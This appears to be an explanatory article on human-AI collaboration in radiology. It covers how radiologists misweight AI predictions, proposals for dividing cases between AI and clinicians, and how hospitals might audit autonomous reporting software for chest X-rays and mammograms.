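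The experiment had three versions. In the largest, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients' cases, 15 in each of four conditions. In another, 33 radiologists read 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without AI and then again with it.

The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs (airspace opacity) and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it. Most chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

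The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the experts'. The radiologists also took 4% longer. Access to clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, a small gain of less than one percentage point on an average error of about 22 points. This shows that the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

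The AI's average effect was close to zero because its benefits and harms cancelled out. Predictions that gave a finding a very low probability helped the radiologists, while predictions in the middle of the range made them do worse. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had been confident that a finding was absent do worse. More information would not, on average, make people do worse if they combined it correctly, so the radiologists must have been combining it wrongly.

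### Two errors in combining opinions

Agarwal and colleagues describe how radiologists combine opinions in terms of odds, the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 80% gives odds of 4. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often that evidence occurs in patients with the disease as in those without it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the researchers can then give each part a weight:

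log(odds with AI) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output)

For a radiologist who combines the two opinions correctly, *b* and *d* both equal 1, and she uses a likelihood ratio that allows for what she already knows. She can go wrong by giving the AI too little weight (*b* lower than *d*), which the researchers call automation neglect. She can also go wrong by treating the AI's opinion as independent of her own, although both come from the same X-ray.

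Suppose 20% of patients have a disease. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts one patient's probability at 70%, while the AI reports 40%. Taken alone, the AI's output raises the probability from 20% to 40%, a likelihood ratio of 2.7. But the AI has analysed the same shadow, so she can't simply apply that ratio to her own estimate. Suppose that, among patients she rates at 70%, an AI output of 40% is 0.6 times as common in those with the disease as in those without it. The correct likelihood ratio is then 0.6, and she should lower her estimate.

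She estimates a second patient's probability at 30%, and the AI reports 2%. The likelihood ratio is 0.08 if she treats the AI as independent, and we suppose the correct ratio is 0.2. The table shows her final estimates, with *d* set to 1 throughout and *b* set to 0.26 where she gives the AI too little weight.

| Radiologist's estimate | First patient (AI reports 40%) | Second patient (AI reports 2%) |
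|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's output | 70% | 30% |
| After combining the opinions correctly | 58% | 8% |
| Too little weight on the AI | 67% | 22% |
| AI treated as independent | 86% | 3% |
| Both errors | 75% | 18% |

If the clinician's only error is giving the AI too little weight, she still moves in the right direction, so the AI can't make her estimates worse. Treating the AI as independent moves her estimate for the first patient in the wrong direction. If she makes both errors, the low weight limits that harm but also loses much of the AI's help on the second patient. A hospital that taught her to trust the AI more, without teaching her that it isn't independent, would make her estimate for the first patient even worse.

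The value of 0.26 is the researchers' estimate of *b* in their best-fitting model, which includes both errors. Their estimate of *d* was 0.88. A model in which radiologists allowed for the overlap gave a *b* of 0.53, still well below 1, but it fitted much worse and could not reproduce the harm from middling predictions. The best-fitting model describes the radiologists' answers but can't show how they reached them. They may have reasoned badly, or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the AI worked.

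### Who should read which case

In the example, the best reader differs between the two patients. For the first, the radiologist working without the AI comes closest to the correct 58%. For the second, the AI's estimate of 2% is closer to the correct 8% than the radiologist's, whether or not she sees the AI's output.

Agarwal and colleagues made a similar comparison with their data on airspace opacity. For each level of the AI's prediction, they calculated whether the AI, a radiologist or a radiologist with AI would give the best result for the cost. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and the AI's at nothing. If missing a finding cost less than $100, the AI would decide almost every case. Even if a miss were extremely costly, radiologists would take part in only 51% of cases, and they would read most of those without the AI. If radiologists combined information correctly, far more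 cases would go to radiologists with AI.

These percentages should not guide a real department. The calculation covers one finding at a time, but a radiologist can skip an X-ray only if the AI can handle every finding that might be on it. The calculation also depends on radiologists reading their remaining cases as they did in the experiment. The 2023 version of the paper was a working paper that had not been peer reviewed.

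It is also uncertain whether clinicians should read their share of the cases without AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a related experiment on fact-checking. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with its prediction. Showing them the prediction added almost nothing, so most of the benefit came from automating the confident cases. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and they put in less effort when the AI was confident.

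A hospital might not need to divide cases if it could correct the errors clinicians make when combining the AI's opinion with their own. In an interview with MIT IDE, Moehring suggests training people to combine probabilities better, or training AI to focus on information that people don't already use. The second approach would make the AI's opinion more independent of the clinician's, so clinicians would be less wrong to treat the two as independent.

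### Radiologists who kept overruling the AI

The prostate study by Chen and colleagues also found that radiologists gave too little weight to an AI that was more accurate than they were. On the 50 scans that appeared in both sessions, the radiologists were 62.5% accurate alone and the AI was 70.0% accurate. With the AI's help, they were 65.7% accurate when they decided first and 64.7% accurate when they saw its answer from the start.

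Before the second session, each radiologist saw a page comparing their own accuracy with the AI's and had to answer a question about it. This did not clearly improve their results. When they overruled the AI in that session, they were right only 35.3% of the time. With only eight radiologists, the study can't show how common it is for clinicians to keep wrongly overruling an AI after being told that it is more accurate, but telling them does not seem to be enough to prevent it.

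Longer experience with AI may have more effect on how much clinicians rely on it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have begun to check it less.

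When these radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not reported, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans taken within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses may have been false alarms, although treatment can also dissolve a clot in that time.

### Too little weight and too much reliance

Even if clinicians give the AI's advice little weight on average, it can still change a decision when they are close to undecided. These results may therefore be consistent with the mammography experiments in which radiologists followed many of the AI's wrong grades.

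Giving the AI the same weight in every case can produce automation bias in one patient's case and under-reliance in another's. Suppose the radiologist in the example gives the AI a weight of 0.26 and orders a scan whenever she thinks disease is more likely than not. She estimates a 45% chance of disease in a healthy patient, and the AI wrongly reports 90%. Her estimate rises to 68%, so she orders an unnecessary scan. She then estimates a 10% chance in a patient who has the disease, and the AI rightly reports 90%. Her estimate rises only to 22%, so she sends the patient home.

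Agarwal and colleagues' data show a similar mixture of gains and losses, which nearly cancelled out. In about a quarter of assessments, their model predicted that the AI would help, and the average error fell by 9.5 percentage points. In the rest, the model predicted either harm or an uncertain effect, and the error rose by 3 to 4 points.

The tasks also differed. In the mammography experiments, the AI showed grades that radiologists could copy, whereas CheXpert gave probabilities that they had to turn into a decision. The term "automation bias" is also confusing because Agarwal and colleagues use it for giving the AI too much weight overall, but most medical studies use it for following wrong output in particular cases. A hospital could therefore find that the same group of radiologists under-relies on AI on average but shows automation bias in the second sense.

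### Who benefits from the AI

Radiologists also differ widely around the average. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 48% of radiologists improved with the AI. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham studied, some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI reported, while others accepted nearly all.

Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis of the chest X-ray data by Yu and colleagues (2024), which found that neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would improve with it. A hospital that wants to give the AI only to those who benefit may therefore be unable to identify them by selecting beginners or weaker readers. In other studies, experience protected readers against wrong advice. The two results are compatible, because an experienced radiologist who resists wrong advice may also resist correct advice and gain nothing overall.

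If researchers use the same readings to measure both a radiologist's skill without AI and her improvement with it, weak readers will seem to benefit most. This is because a radiologist who happens to have a bad day without AI will probably do better next time, with or without it. Researchers can avoid this false pattern by measuring skill on one set of patients and improvement on another.

Self-knowledge may be a better guide than experience to which radiologists benefit from AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found that radiologists with more realistic beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from the AI. This may be because radiologists need to know when they are likely to be wrong before they can decide when to defer.

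### Rajpurkar and Topol's proposal

Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-authored the chest X-ray experiment, and Eric Topol extended the argument into a general proposal for separate roles in a 2025 editorial. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar told RSNA. If the AI and the radiologist handle different tasks or patients, the radiologist has to make that judgement less often.

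Rajpurkar and Topol's AI-first and doctor-first models divide the work on each patient between the AI and the radiologist. The radiologist still has to check the AI's work in both models, since a mistake in the patient history the AI assembles can mislead the radiologist, and a mistake in the report it drafts can mislead the referring doctor. Rajpurkar and Topol think AI needs to become much better at handling clinical context before hospitals can use the AI-first model widely.

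The model they favour divides the patients instead. Carey, in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*, lists three versions:

- The AI rules out normal cases, and radiologists read the rest.
- The AI's estimate of risk determines how many people read a case, as in MASAI.
- The complexity of each case determines whether the AI, a radiologist or both should handle it.

Only the first and third versions can leave a patient without a human reader. MASAI's results therefore support the second version but don't show that AI can safely clear cases alone.

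Rajpurkar also expects hospitals to switch between models. A trauma centre might have the AI read chest X-rays first overnight and have doctors read them first when teaching. A radiologist who works under both arrangements would have to remember which checks are hers on each shift. Nobody has yet tested the proposed framework as a whole. The editorial calls for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes.

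### Finding the cases that AI can handle alone

A confident prediction is not enough to identify the cases that an AI can safely handle alone. Suppose an AI gives each of 1,000 X-rays a 1% chance of disease, and its probabilities are accurate. Ten of these patients will have the disease. If a radiologist would have found eight of them, leaving the X-rays to the AI means missing those eight, even though its confidence was justified. If she would have found none, her reading would have added nothing. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) makes this point mathematically. It suggests putting one partner in charge of only the "obvious" cases, but notes that a prediction close to 0% or 100% does not by itself make a case obvious.

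Hospitals can test a rule for dividing cases on past exams. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a Dutch study in which the AI would read a mammogram alone only when its uncertainty was low. The researchers set the uncertainty thresholds using data from half of the women and tested the thresholds on the rest. With one measure of uncertainty, the AI would have missed only one cancer that the human readers had found. But the human readings came from ordinary screening, so the study can't show how radiologists would perform if they read only the mammograms the AI was unsure about.

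Those radiologists would have a harder job without the quick, normal cases that give them a rest and remind them what healthy tissue looks like. They might also lose some of the skill needed to take over if the software failed. But disease would be more common among their cases, which could help them stay alert.

The hospital would also reduce radiologists' reading time by a smaller percentage than their caseload. In PRAIM, radiologists spent about half as long on mammograms tagged "normal" as on those without a tag or alert. If a service had equal numbers of each and let the AI clear the tagged ones, its radiologists would read 50% fewer mammograms but save only about 35% of their reading time.

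### Software that reports without a reader

Some products already work without a human reader. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. A primary care clinic can act on its result without a specialist interpreting the images. Staff still have to take usable photographs and refer patients with a positive result to an eye specialist. They also have to invite the other patients back for regular screening, which gives the clinic another chance to find disease that the software missed.

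A patient with a chest X-ray may have no such second chance. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification for autonomous chest X-ray analysis in 2022, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. Sectra, which bought the company in April 2026, says in *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* that the software signs off X-rays it classifies as normal. Radiologists read the others with the AI's findings marked on the images. The product therefore combines replacement with concurrent reading, whereas under Agarwal and colleagues' calculation, radiologists would read most of their cases without AI.

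Breast screening may follow. Blake (2026) writes in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that software from the company Vara gained European certification in September 2026 to report normal mammograms without a radiologist's review. In the United States, the head of New York's public hospital system said the system could replace many radiologists with AI if regulation permitted, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026).

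When no one reads the normal cases, most of the checking happens before and after the software's decision. Oxipit begins by running ChestLink on a hospital's past X-rays, sometimes covering a couple of years, to estimate how many it could clear with high certainty. Comparing its results with the old reports can reveal disagreements, but not abnormalities that both the software and the original radiologist missed. In a Danish test of ChestLink, described in AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*, two chest radiologists reread 1,529 X-rays without seeing the AI's results, and a third settled their disagreements.

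Sectra recommends the autonomous version for hospitals that already use a semi-autonomous one, in which X-rays the software classifies as normal stay on the radiologists' list. This stage can be a good test of the software, but only if the radiologists can't see which X-rays it classifies as normal. If they can, they may search those X-rays less carefully, and the hospital could mistake their agreement for proof that the software is safe.

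A hospital that switches to autonomous reporting needs to have radiologists reread a random sample of the X-rays the software clears. In a press release about 10,000 Finnish X-rays, Oxipit (2022) reported a sensitivity of 99.8%, a specificity of 36.4% and no missed critical findings. If 30% of 10,000 X-rays were abnormal, software with those figures would clear about 2,550, including six abnormal ones. A radiologist who reread 300 of the cleared X-rays would find none of the six about half the time. Even if she found no errors, the software could be missing an abnormality in one of every 100 X-rays it cleared, more than four times the rate in this example. The hospital would need to reread about 3,000 cleared X-rays without finding an error to be reasonably sure the rate was below one in 1,000.
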